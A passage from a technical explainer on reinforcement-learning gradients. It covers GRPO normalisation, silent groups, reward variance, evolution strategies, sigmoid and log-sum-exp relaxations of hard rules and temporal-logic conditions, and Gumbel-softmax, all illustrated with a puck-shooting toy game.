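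A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and multiplies the score of every token in the answer by this weight. The group's mean serves as the baseline. It does depend slightly on the answer it is applied to, but for a group of G this only shrinks the average gradient by a factor of (G − 1)/G, which a larger step size cancels. Practical versions also reuse each batch for several updates, reweight old answers by how much their probability has changed, and cap that reweighting.

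Dividing by the standard deviation changes more than the step size. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of the G answers are right, the update for the prompt on the first step after sampling is exactly

√(k(G − k))/G × (average score of the right answers − average score of the wrong ones).

The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 when 8 of 16 answers are right and 0.24 when only 1 is. Without the division, the factor would be the standard deviation squared, or 0.25 and 0.06. The division therefore about doubles the weight of a group with one right answer relative to an evenly split group.

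With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. A small gain in success rate counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a success rate of 5% or 95% as on one at 50%. GRPO's objective is thus a surrogate, although it is computed entirely from the true outcome. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they can favour different policies when improving on one prompt makes another worse. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it maximises the success rate itself.

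### Groups without signal

If every answer in a group passes, or every answer fails, each reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. For a prompt with success rate p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Suppose the model solves a prompt 2.27% of the time, as often as the shooter scores from an aim of 3. With groups of 16 answers, about 69% of groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so the trainer generates about 52 answers for each group that contributes. With groups of 64, only 23% contribute nothing, but each group takes four times as many answers.

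Silent groups do not bias the plain estimator, just as a batch of misses in the shooting game contributes nothing but leaves the average correct. They do waste computation and make updates noisier, and the effect can be large. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with 64 recorded attempts each by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups of 8, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64 would be silent.

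They describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because the model got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong. That figure is probably too high. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 64 times in a row more often than not, so it would solve some of these problems in a larger group.

Silence also doesn't fully explain why some prompts improve slowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which each prompt contributed to training with groups of 8. Slowly improving prompts contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But none of the 156 prompts in the analysis was silent throughout all five runs, and 35 of them improved slowly even though they contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

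### Filtering and resampling

The best-known remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system whose objective includes only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), in DAPO's "dynamic sampling" step the trainer samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps the number of prompts in each batch constant.

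The method saves updates but not the computation spent on generating answers, because the trainer has to generate complete answers before it can identify which groups to discard. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) raises this objection and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand and generating answers only for prompts of intermediate difficulty.

The measured effects are mixed. Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation of 6,000 prompts. Success on the hardest quarter of the prompts rose fastest with dynamic sampling, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. On the same prompts, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. However, each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so, unlike in a language model, training on one prompt could not help or harm performance on another.

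*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found that plain GRPO did better on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters than GRPO with silent groups filtered out and replaced, so it left filtering out of its experiments with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *ReNCE* (2026), which uses a different training objective, found that keeping only prompts on which at least half the answers were wrong worked better than removing only the silent groups. These results come from different methods and models, so they don't establish when filtering is worthwhile.

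Another approach, *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), makes silent groups rarer by sampling correlated answers instead of independent ones, which covers more of the model's possible answers. In its experiments, this produced fewer silent groups throughout training and reached the same success rate in 50% fewer steps. That is the largest gain among these results, but the method's own developers reported it.

Some methods try to extract a signal from silent groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one, RL-ZVP, that weights tokens by how uncertain the model was when it chose them. This keeps training going, but the signal comes from the model's uncertainty rather than from differences in outcome, so to that extent it is a surrogate.

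### Accurate rewards that barely vary

More samples reduce the noise in an estimate, but they can't make the true slope steeper. The slope of the average reward equals the covariance between the reward and the score, so it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. In the shooting game, the score always has a standard deviation of 1. At an aim of 5, the reward has a standard deviation of only 0.006, so the slope is at most 0.006.

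*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to language models. The paper studies reward models, which are networks trained to imitate human preferences between answers. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two rewards are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

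Razin and colleagues prove that training is then slow even with exact gradients. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward under the initial policy. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

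In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models, using another reward model in place of human judgement as the ground truth. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between rewards, so its reward variance was 0.11. Training on it raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training on models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on some of these inaccurate models even worked better than training on the ground truth itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

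The advantage disappeared with longer training. The ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit their errors. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward, and a combination of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models. Multiplying a model's rewards by 10 would raise their variance without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them.

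The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. The same goal gives a variance of 0.25 at an aim of 1 and 0.00003 at an aim of 5. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with language models, where the best reward model for one initial policy was not the best for another.

This suggests changing the situations the policy practises in while keeping the reward the same. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a beginner who trains against a grandmaster-level chess program and loses every game, so every action looks equally bad. In self-play, the policy instead plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so it sees both wins and losses, and its opponent improves along with it. Other trainers start with easier tasks and gradually raise the difficulty. The shooter could practise from aims near the goal, though this helps only if what it learns carries over to the harder case.

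### Noise on the parameters

Evolution strategies apply the same derivation to the parameters instead of the actions. Before each game, the trainer adds random noise to every parameter, and the policy keeps the altered values until the game ends. If F(θ) is the return with parameters θ, z is a list of standard normal numbers and σ sets the amount of noise, the estimate is

(F(θ + σz) − F(θ)) × z / σ.

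The estimate's average is the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average return over parameters near θ. The unperturbed return F(θ) is the baseline. Neither the game nor the policy has to be differentiable, so the policy can always play its highest-rated move.

Adding noise can help the player hit goals that it would otherwise almost never hit. Suppose the shooter aims at 5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the aim before each shot. Combined with the wobble, this gives a spread of about 2.24 and raises the chance of scoring from one in 31,600 to one in 30. But at the best aim, the noise lowers the chance of scoring from 0.68 to 0.35, so the trainer has to reduce it as the aim improves or remove it after training. In a game with one action, a larger wobble would have the same effect. The two methods differ in longer games, where evolution strategies draw noise once per game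 instead of once per action.

As a result, the variance doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but the estimate gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Each game compares returns along one random direction in parameter space. If the objective is roughly linear over the range of the noise, 1,000 random directions capture on average about 0.1% of the squared length of the gradient of a million-parameter network. The score-function estimator doesn't need to sample directions in parameter space, because differentiating the policy shows how each parameter affects each action's probability. Evolution strategies therefore suit problems best when games are long, parameters are few or the policy isn't differentiable. But Videau and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2017 work, which trained thousands of network weights this way, as a significant exception to the rule that black-box methods don't scale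 to deep networks.

Andelfinger and Cai use a version of this estimator for simulations whose inputs are whole numbers, such as the number of seconds a traffic light stays green. Their method, dimensional peeking, reduces the variance by carrying several alternative values of each input through a run, alongside the value being simulated. At every branch, it discards the alternatives that would have taken a different path. Because the remaining values all followed the same path, the run has already computed their results, and the method averages these, weighted by the values' probabilities. This doesn't change the estimate's expected value.

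They tested dimensional peeking on a traffic simulator, a hotel that decides how many rooms to offer at each fare, and a newsvendor that sets prices and stock levels. The last column compares how quickly gradient methods with and without peeking, each at its best settings, reached 75% of the improvement that the method with peeking eventually found.

| Simulation | Inputs to choose | Variance reduced by a factor of | Extra running time | Speed-up |
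|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 144 | 2.55 | 9% | 1.02 |
| Hotel | 56 | 7.53 | 28% | 2.60 |
| Newsvendor | 1,000 | 1.45 | 22% | 4.10 |

The newsvendor problem had the smallest reduction in variance but the largest speed-up, so the reduction alone is a poor guide to the time saved. The traffic problem gained almost nothing. Andelfinger and Cai suggest that its variance, about a thousandth of that in the other problems, was already too low to matter.

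Averaging over runs that follow the same path also barely reduces the variance when success is rare. With an aim of 3, the shooter could replace the wobble of each goal with the average wobble of all goals, −2.37, but this would reduce the variance by only about 2%, because almost all the noise comes from whether a shot scores.

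## Replacing hard rules with smooth ones

When goals are rare, the score-function estimator needs a great many shots to detect a slope. A designer who can edit the game's code can instead relax the rules so that every shot, including a miss, has a slope.

### Rewriting a rule

Most of the work is in replacing thresholds. The usual replacement is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

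S(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The rule "a is greater than b" becomes S((a − b)/τ), where S is the sigmoid function and τ is the temperature. In the shooting game, the puck scores if 1 − |x| is at least 0, so the relaxed reward is S((1 − |x|)/τ). At a temperature of 0.1, a puck that stops at x = 0.9 gets 0.73 instead of 1, and one that stops at x = 1.1 gets 0.27 instead of 0.

Thresholds now return numbers between 0 and 1, so the logic that joins them also needs new definitions. In 2024, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, described JaxPlan, a planner that makes these replacements automatically:

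| Hard rule | Smooth replacement |
|---|---|
| a > b | S((a − b)/τ) |
| a equals b | sech²((a − b)/τ), a bump of height 1 |
| not p | 1 − p |
| p and q | p × q |
| p or q | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) |
| all of several conditions | the product of their values |
| if c then a else b | c × a + (1 − c) × b |
| position of the largest value | average position, weighted towards large values |

The product of p and q is one of a family of "and" operators that logicians call t-norms, which also includes the minimum of p and q. In any t-norm, the order and grouping of the inputs don't matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining p with "true" gives p. All t-norms agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. JaxPlan also relaxes random draws and choices from a list, which need a different method.

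The pyRDDLGym documentation for JaxPlan has an example that uses most of the table. A program returns 1 if x and y are both positive or both not positive, and −1 otherwise. With x = 2, y = 1 and a temperature of 1, "x > 0" has the value S(2) = 0.881 and "y > 0" has the value S(1) = 0.731. "Both positive" is their product, 0.644, and "both not positive" is 0.119 × 0.269 = 0.032. Joining these with "or" gives 0.655, so the relaxed program returns 0.655 × 1 + 0.345 × (−1) = 0.31. The original program returns 1 here and has zero slope, while the relaxed one has a slope of 0.32 with respect to y.

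Two programs that are equivalent in ordinary logic can have different relaxations. At x = y = 0, the relaxed program returns −0.125. The programmer could equally have added the two values instead of using "or", because x and y can't be both positive and both not positive, and the result would then be 0. Similarly, "p and p" becomes p², which is less than p. Long lists of conditions make this worse. If 100 conditions are all nearly true, with a value of 0.95 each, their product is only 0.006.

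Smoothing a rule that depends on a count can also give the wrong value at the threshold. *pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022), a tool that turns written descriptions of planning problems into simulators, uses a version of the Game of Life as an example. A living cell meets the survival condition if it has at least two and at most three living neighbours. It is alive at the next step with probability 0.9 if it meets the condition and 0.1 if it doesn't. If a sigmoid centred on 2 replaces "at least two", it gives a value of 0.5 when the cell has exactly two neighbours, whatever the temperature. At low temperatures, that cell's relaxed chance of survival is therefore about 0.5 instead of 0.9. Moving the centre to 1.5 fixes this, since a count is never 1.5 under the real rules.

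The documentation warns that the relaxations of "equal", "greater" and "less" need not add up to 1. With the 2024 formulas, they add up to 2 when a equals b, because "equal" gives 1 and the other two give 0.5 each. It also warns that errors can accumulate over many steps, since each step starts from the relaxed result of the previous one.

### The temperature sets the slope

For a puck to the right of centre, the slope of the relaxed reward is

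−S(u) × (1 − S(u)) / τ, where u = (1 − x)/τ.

At x = 3 and a temperature of 1, u is −2 and S(u) is about 0.119, so the slope is −0.119 × 0.881 = −0.105. At a temperature of 0.1, u is −20 and S(u) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by 0.1 gives a slope of about −2 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small to be useful for training.

| Temperature | Relaxed reward at x = 3 | Slope at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.269 | −0.098 |
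| 1 | 0.119 | −0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | −0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | −0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | −0.00000002 |

The slope is steepest at a temperature of about 1.3. In general, the temperature that gives the steepest slope is about two-thirds of the puck's distance to the post, so the best temperature falls as the puck gets closer. Very high temperatures also flatten the curve, because they spread the same rise over a longer distance.

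Gimelfarb and colleagues describe the same trade-off between high gradient error and vanishing gradients. They tuned the setting separately for each planning problem. JaxPlan's configuration uses a weight equal to one divided by the temperature, so the weight of 20 in the documentation's sample configuration corresponds to a temperature of 0.05. The 2024 paper uses τ for both quantities. In its statement that the error disappears as τ grows, τ is the weight.

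### A trap beside the goal

With a single goal, a high temperature does little harm, because the relaxed reward is highest at the centre of the goal at every temperature. This changes when the game has a second rule. Suppose a trap from 1 to 2 costs the player a point, and the designer relaxes each interval as a product of two sigmoids:

goal = S((x + 1)/τ) × S((1 − x)/τ)

trap = S((x − 1)/τ) × S((2 − x)/τ)

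relaxed reward = goal − trap.

At a temperature of 2, a puck at x = 0 gets S(0.5) × S(0.5) = 0.387 for the goal and loses S(−0.5) × S(1) = 0.276 for the trap, which leaves 0.111. The same calculation gives these values for other positions.

| Stopping point x | Real score | Relaxed goal | Relaxed trap | Relaxed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| −1.56 | 0 | 0.337 | 0.186 | 0.151 |
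| −0.5 | 1 | 0.382 | 0.249 | 0.132 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.387 | 0.276 | 0.111 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.340 | 0.316 | 0.024 |

The relaxed reward is highest at about −1.56, outside the goal, where the real score is 0. A small move left from there lowers the goal term and the trap term at the same rate, about 0.059 per unit, so the slope is zero. A player who starts at the centre of the goal and follows the gradient leaves the goal. Even a puck at −3 gets a higher relaxed reward than one at 0, and a puck in the middle of the trap gets a positive relaxed reward.

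Caution about the trap, which would be sensible for a player whose hand wobbles, explains only part of the shift. A sigmoid gives the chance that a puck ends up on the correct side of a line after a random displacement, if the displacement follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Using four sigmoids amounts to giving each line its own displacement, so the same puck can count as both left of 1 for the goal and right of 1 for the trap. If a single displacement of the same size applied to all four lines, the best aim would be about −0.87, which is still inside the goal.

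A lower temperature moves the best point back into the goal, but creates a different problem for a player who starts on the far side of the trap:

| Temperature | Best x for the relaxed reward | Real score there | Slope at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.56 | 0 | −0.024 |
| 1.35 | −0.93 | 1 | −0.004 |
| 1 | −0.61 | 1 | +0.044 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 1 | +0.167 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 | 1 | +0.0005 |

A positive slope moves the player right, away from both the trap and the goal. At a temperature of 1 or below, the trap's penalty at x = 3 changes faster than the goal's reward, so the player learns only to get away from the trap. If the temperature is fixed, a player who starts at 3 can reach the goal only when the temperature is between about 1.3 and 1.4.

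The usual remedy is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. At a temperature of 2, the player moves from 3 across the trap to −1.56. If the designer then lowers the temperature to 0.5, the slope at −1.56 is +0.35, and the player moves right, into the goal. This works because nothing lies between −1.56 and the goal. If there were a second trap between them, lowering the temperature could leave the player stuck on the wrong side of it.

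### Relaxed rules in planning problems

In the 2024 tests, Gimelfarb and colleagues let JaxPlan replan after every action, so it could correct earlier mistakes. They scored each planner on a scale where 0 matched the better of doing nothing and acting at random, and 1 matched the best planner in the comparison. On problems with both continuous and discrete quantities, JaxPlan scored at least 0.97 at power generation, heating, reservoir control and flying drones, but between 0 and 0.2 at race car driving. On a purely discrete problem, choosing courses with prerequisites, it scored between 0.14 and 0.19. GurobiPlan, which keeps the discrete choices exact, scored 0.79 on the same problem when it had five seconds per decision. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that the problem requires working backwards from the final course through its prerequisites, which is hard for a planner that searches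 forwards.

Aroosh and Taitler (2026) show how relaxation changes the power-generation problem in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*. A controller sets the output of several generators to meet a demand that depends on the weather. Its reward is the revenue from the demand it meets, minus the costs of production and of changing output. The rules also include three hard steps: a generator runs only above a minimum output, any shortfall incurs a fixed penalty, and switching a generator on has a fixed cost.

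The reward was drawn as a surface for two generators, each held at a constant output between 1 and 6. Under the exact rules, the surface has large flat regions separated by cliffs. A slight relaxation keeps this shape, including the flat regions and steep transitions, so the gradient is still poor. A moderate relaxation gives better gradients but moves the best settings and changes how settings rank. A strong relaxation makes the surface smooth and easy to climb, but its best point may be poor or even infeasible under the exact rules.

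Their remedy is to keep the relaxation slight, with a weight of 100 (a temperature of 0.01), and add random noise to the actions during training. Unlike the score-function estimator, the method still differentiates the reward along each trajectory. Before each update, it runs the policy without noise and measures how strongly the total reward responds to the action at each step. It then runs the policy again, with more noise at the steps where the response was stronger, and uses this second run to update the policy.

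They tested the method on three problems, each in two sizes. Every method trained a small network for 3,000 updates, with one 120-step run per update, and they repeated this with 20 random seeds. They then measured performance under the real rules. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also trained on the real rules because it doesn't differentiate them. The table gives average total reward in thousands, and higher is better.

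| Method | Power, 7 generators | Power, 11 generators | Heating, 10 zones | Heating, 20 zones | 15 reservoirs | 30 reservoirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −120 | −120 | −4,707 | −5,799 | −1,567 | −3,821 |
| Relaxation, no noise | −39 | −58 | −3,268 | −5,799 | −684 | −2,220 |
| JaxPlan | −45 | −54 | −2,987 | −5,793 | −689 | −2,364 |
| Fixed noise of 1 | −7 | 16 | −1,694 | −5,799 | −250 | −1,218 |
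| Fixed noise of 3 | −5 | 14 | −1,556 | −5,799 | −248 | −1,116 |
| Adaptive noise | 10 | 17 | −1,371 | −2,087 | −247 | −816 |

Adding noise helped a lot on five of the six problems, even when its size was fixed. On the sixth, heating 20 zones, only adaptive noise made progress. Its advantage over fixed noise is less clear elsewhere. With 11 generators and with 15 reservoirs, the gap between adaptive noise and the better fixed setting is much smaller than the variation between seeds. PPO's poor results are weak evidence of its potential, because it trained for only 360,000 steps (3,000 runs of 120 steps), and such methods often train for many millions. JaxPlan's results also depend on how it is run, since it did very well at power generation in 2024, when it replanned after every action and had its settings tuned for each problem.

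The shooting game suggests why noise helps. At a temperature of 0.1, the relaxed reward has a slope of −2 × 10⁻⁸ for a noiseless shot at 3. If the hand wobbles, a few shots land close to the post, where the relaxed reward is steep, and the average slope becomes −0.057, close to the true slope of −0.054 for a wobbling hand. With a hard threshold, the average slope would still be 0. The player needs about 28 shots for the typical error to equal the slope, compared with 44 for the score-function estimator. At a temperature of 0.01, the number rises to about 310 because the steep part is ten times narrower, so fewer shots land on it.

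JaxPlan has since gained a similar safeguard. According to the pyRDDLGym documentation, since version 2.0 it has also run a method that adds noise to the policy's parameters, much like evolution strategies, in case the relaxation is poor. The documentation recommends comparing the training loss with the test loss to see when the optimiser has stopped making real progress.

### Conditions over time

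Many objectives concern a whole trajectory. Suppose the player can nudge the puck several times, and the puck must reach the goal at some step without ever touching the trap. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions. It gives every trajectory a robustness, a signed number that measures how strongly the trajectory satisfies or violates the condition.

The calculation starts with a margin for each simple condition at each step. The margin is positive or zero if the condition holds and negative if it doesn't. For "in the goal" it is 1 − |x|, and for "outside the trap" it is |x − 1.5| − 0.5. The other rules combine these margins:

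- "A and B" takes the minimum of the two, and "A or B" takes the maximum.
- "Always A" takes the minimum over all steps, and "eventually A" takes the maximum.
- "A until B" takes, for each step, the minimum of B's margin there and all of A's margins up to that step. The result is the maximum of these values over the steps at which B may happen.

Suppose the puck stops at −2.5, −1.4, 0.3 and 0.7.

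| Step | Position | Margin for the goal | Margin for avoiding the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

"Eventually in the goal" has a robustness of 0.7, from step 3, and "always outside the trap" has a robustness of 0.3, from step 4. The robustness of the whole condition is the smaller of the two, so the puck satisfies it by a margin of 0.3.

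Robustness usually has a slope, unlike a plain yes or no, but the slope comes from a single step. The minimum and the maximum each return one of their inputs, so a small change in any other input has no effect (ties aside). Here only the puck's position at step 4 matters, and following the gradient moves it left. Earlier nudges get some gradient because they affect that position, but the gradient doesn't take into account the margins at the other three steps. When another step becomes the worst, the gradient changes suddenly.

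### When a smooth maximum gives the wrong sign

A common way to spread the gradient over several steps is to replace the maximum of m values z₁, …, z_m with the log-sum-exp function,

(1/β) × log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_m)),

where β is the sharpness, or one divided by the temperature. Each value then gets part of the gradient, and larger values get more.

The log-sum-exp is always at least as large as the maximum, so it can be positive when the maximum is negative. Suppose the puck sits at −1.2 for three steps, so all three goal margins are −0.2. The maximum is also −0.2, which is negative because the puck never enters the goal. At a sharpness of 1, the log-sum-exp is −0.2 + log 3 = +0.90, so an optimiser that requires a positive robustness accepts the trajectory. The sign is correct only when the sharpness is above (log 3)/0.2, or about 5.5. For 300 steps at the same position, it must be above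 about 28.5.

A smoothed robustness is sound if it is negative for every trajectory that violates the condition. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) compares several sound alternatives with a new one. The simplest subtracts the log-sum-exp's largest possible excess, log m/β, which brings the three equal margins back to −0.2. Another replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards the larger values, which can't exceed the maximum. The generalised-mean robustness, which some of the same researchers published in 2025, uses different kinds of average for positive and negative margins so that its sign always matches that of the exact robustness.

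A sound smooth rule can still give an unhelpful gradient. Suppose a robot briefly enters a forbidden zone and then waits just outside it. The longer it waits, the more steps have margins close to the worst one. Under the corrected log-sum-exp, each of these steps gets some of the gradient, so the steps that need to change may get very little.

The new method gives weight only to values near the maximum. For a maximum, the weight on value z_i is

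max(z_i − c, 0)/γ,

where γ sets the amount of smoothing and c is the cut-off that makes the weights add up to 1. Any value below c gets exactly zero weight. Machine learning researchers call this weighting sparsemax. For a minimum, the same formula applies with all the signs reversed. If k violating steps are worse than all the others by at least Δ, then together they get a weight of at least kΔ/γ, or all of it if that number exceeds 1, however long the robot waits. With the corrected log-sum-exp, the weight can fall towards zero as the wait grows, if Δ is smaller than the largest error the smoothing allows.

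Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay out of a red zone until it was in a green one. The robot's path cut up to 0.015 metres into the red zone, and the robot then waited 0.023 metres outside it. The table shows the smoothed robustness of this path after a 3-second wait and the share of the gradient that went to the steps inside the red zone. It also shows the robustness of the path that an optimiser found when it started from this one and required a smoothed robustness of at least zero.

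| Measure | Smoothed value (exact value −0.015) | Share after 3 seconds | Share after 130 seconds | Exact robustness of the new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | +0.024 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.058 |
| Corrected log-sum-exp | −0.076 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Generalised mean, first setting | −0.0001 | 0.043 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Generalised mean, second setting | −0.009 | 0.71 | 0.60 | under 0.001 |
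| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.087 |

Plain log-sum-exp gave the wrong sign because the robot was in the green zone at all 21 steps that could complete the "until" condition. The same violation determined the value at each of those steps, so the maximum was over 21 equal values. The optimiser then found a path that went deeper into the red zone, 0.058 metres, while meeting every smoothed constraint.

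In a second test, a robot arm reached too early into a zone reserved for a person during a 40-second task. Sparsemax and the second setting of the generalised mean both typically found a valid path after one or two updates, while the corrected log-sum-exp took 17 to 20. After 100 updates, the typical robustness, or safety margin, was about 0.17 with sparsemax, 0.09 with the corrected log-sum-exp and 0.01 with the generalised mean. The generalised mean has no built-in margin, so it tends to stop close to the limit.

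The larger margin also makes sparsemax reject valid paths that pass close to the limit. In 3 of 32 runs of the 40-second task, it never met its own constraint. It gives no signal about steps just below the cut-off, which could soon become the worst. The results come from the method's own developers and apply to optimisers that use only first derivatives.

### Soft states for a logical rule

Robustness depends on the whole trajectory, which makes it awkward for reinforcement learning methods that expect a reward at each step based only on the current state. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses linear temporal logic instead. This logic also has "always", "eventually" and "until", but it uses only whether each condition holds at a step, not by how much. Software can turn any formula in this logic into an automaton,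 a machine that updates its state at each step based on which conditions hold. Adding the automaton's state to the game's state gives the policy the memory it needs.

For "reach the goal and never touch the trap", the automaton needs three states: waiting, done and failed. It starts in waiting, moves to done when the puck is in the goal, and moves from either state to failed if the puck touches the trap. It never leaves failed. A trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton keeps returning to an accepting state forever, which here means staying in done.

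These moves are hard steps, so Bozkurt and colleagues replace them with probabilities. Each condition holds with a probability given by a sigmoid of its margin, and the probability of a combination of conditions is the product of their probabilities. The automaton then has a probability of being in each state. To calculate the new probability of a state, the method multiplies the probability of each current state by the probability of the conditions that lead from it to the new state, and adds up the results.

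Suppose the puck stops at 0.8 and the temperature is 0.2. "In the goal" has a margin of 0.2 and a probability of S(1) = 0.731. "In the trap" has a margin of −0.2 and a probability of S(−1) = 0.269. Starting from waiting, the automaton's probabilities become:

- failed: 0.269
- done: 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534
- waiting: 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.197

If the next nudge takes the puck to 0, the probabilities become 0.274 for failed, 0.725 for done and 0.001 for waiting. Under the real rules, the puck has been in the goal at both steps and the automaton is certainly in done. The relaxed automaton keeps a 27% chance of failure for the rest of the game because of one near miss.

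The reward at each step is (1 − β) times the probability of being in an accepting state. Later rewards are discounted by β in proportion to that probability and by γ, which is much closer to 1, in proportion to the rest. With hard states, the average return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as γ and β approach 1, β more slowly than γ. With soft states, the return is also differentiable.

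Bozkurt and colleagues give a bound on the difference between the hard and soft returns. Suppose every condition is true or false by at least some tolerance, and let p be the sigmoid's value at that tolerance. With n conditions, they bound the difference by

1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(1 − p)ⁿ).

A steeper sigmoid brings p closer to 1 and makes the bound smaller. But the bound seems too small when there is more than one condition. Its proof assumes the worst case is when the soft labels get every condition wrong at once, although one wrong condition can be enough to change the result. Suppose the puck rests in the goal forever, with p = 0.9933 for both conditions and β = 0.99. The hard return is 1, and the bound allows a difference of 0.0045. But at every step, 0.67% of the remaining probability moves to failed and never returns. With γ very close to 1, the soft return is about 0.77, so the actual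 difference is about 0.23. The bound causes no trouble if the sigmoid is steep enough that the computer rounds its values to exactly 0 or 1, which Bozkurt and colleagues say happens in practice, but the slope is then also zero.

One example of the method is a car that starts at 10 metres per second and brakes at a constant rate. It must stop in a parking area without driving onto the grass beyond it, so it must brake at between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. The soft return follows the hard one closely but smooths its jumps at those two limits. Away from the limits the slope is still small, so a low-noise estimate of it matters as much as a smooth reward.

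The main experiments simulated a pole on a cart and three walking robots, with one, two and four legs. The robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height at all times, repeatedly return to a safer height, reach a target speed and then stop. Two methods, SHAC and AHAC, differentiated through the simulator and the soft reward, while PPO and SAC used only the reward's value. Each method trained for 100 million steps with five random seeds.

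On the cart, SHAC and AHAC reached returns above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, within 20 million steps. SAC never learned a useful policy, and PPO failed on one seed. On the one-legged robot, SHAC and AHAC again passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, while PPO needed all 100 million. On the other two robots, PPO levelled off at a worse policy. Overall, the paper reports returns up to twice those of PPO and SAC.

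SHAC and AHAC are different algorithms from PPO and SAC, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the smooth reward caused the improvement. Training SHAC and AHAC on the hard reward gives stronger evidence. Their results fell sharply on every task, mostly to below those of PPO and SAC, and neither learned a reasonable policy for the two-legged and four-legged robots. PPO and SAC did equally well with either reward, as expected, since they never differentiate it. On much simpler formulas, such as "eventually reach this speed", all four methods succeeded.

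Bozkurt and colleagues evaluated all the methods using the soft reward, so the reported returns are only a proxy for how often the robots satisfied the formulas. Their method also needs a simulator with useful derivatives, and it doesn't extend directly to games with discrete states, such as chess.

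## Differentiating through discrete moves and game physics

A gradient method can use a smooth reward only if the gradient can pass from the reward back to the policy. This was possible for the robots in the last section because they pushed with continuous forces in a simulator that computes its own derivatives. Choosing a discrete move from a list, as a chess player does, blocks the gradient completely. Game physics usually lets the gradient through, but sudden changes, such as a puck bouncing off a wall, can make it enormous or wrong.

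### Making a discrete move soft

Suppose the shooter has no wobble and can only choose from three fixed pushes. The left push stops the puck at −2, the centre push at 0.5 and the right push at 2, so only the centre push scores. The policy gives each push an adjustable rating and turns the ratings into probabilities, which are currently 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation makes this choice differentiable. It first draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each push and computes −log(−log u), which statisticians call Gumbel noise. It adds this noise to the logarithm of the push's probability to get a total g. If the player simply took the push with the largest total, each push would come up with exactly its own probability. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, state this result as the Gumbel-max trick. The trick moves the randomness out of the policy, because the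 noise doesn't depend on the ratings, but taking the largest total is still a hard step. The relaxation replaces it with weights that add up to 1:

weight of push i = e^(g_i/τ) / (sum of e^(g_j/τ) over all pushes j),

where τ is the temperature.

Suppose the three random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the totals are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24. The centre push has the highest total, so it is chosen, although the left push was more likely beforehand. The soft version puts the puck at the weighted average of the three pushes' stopping points. The last column shows how fast the centre push's weight rises with its rating.

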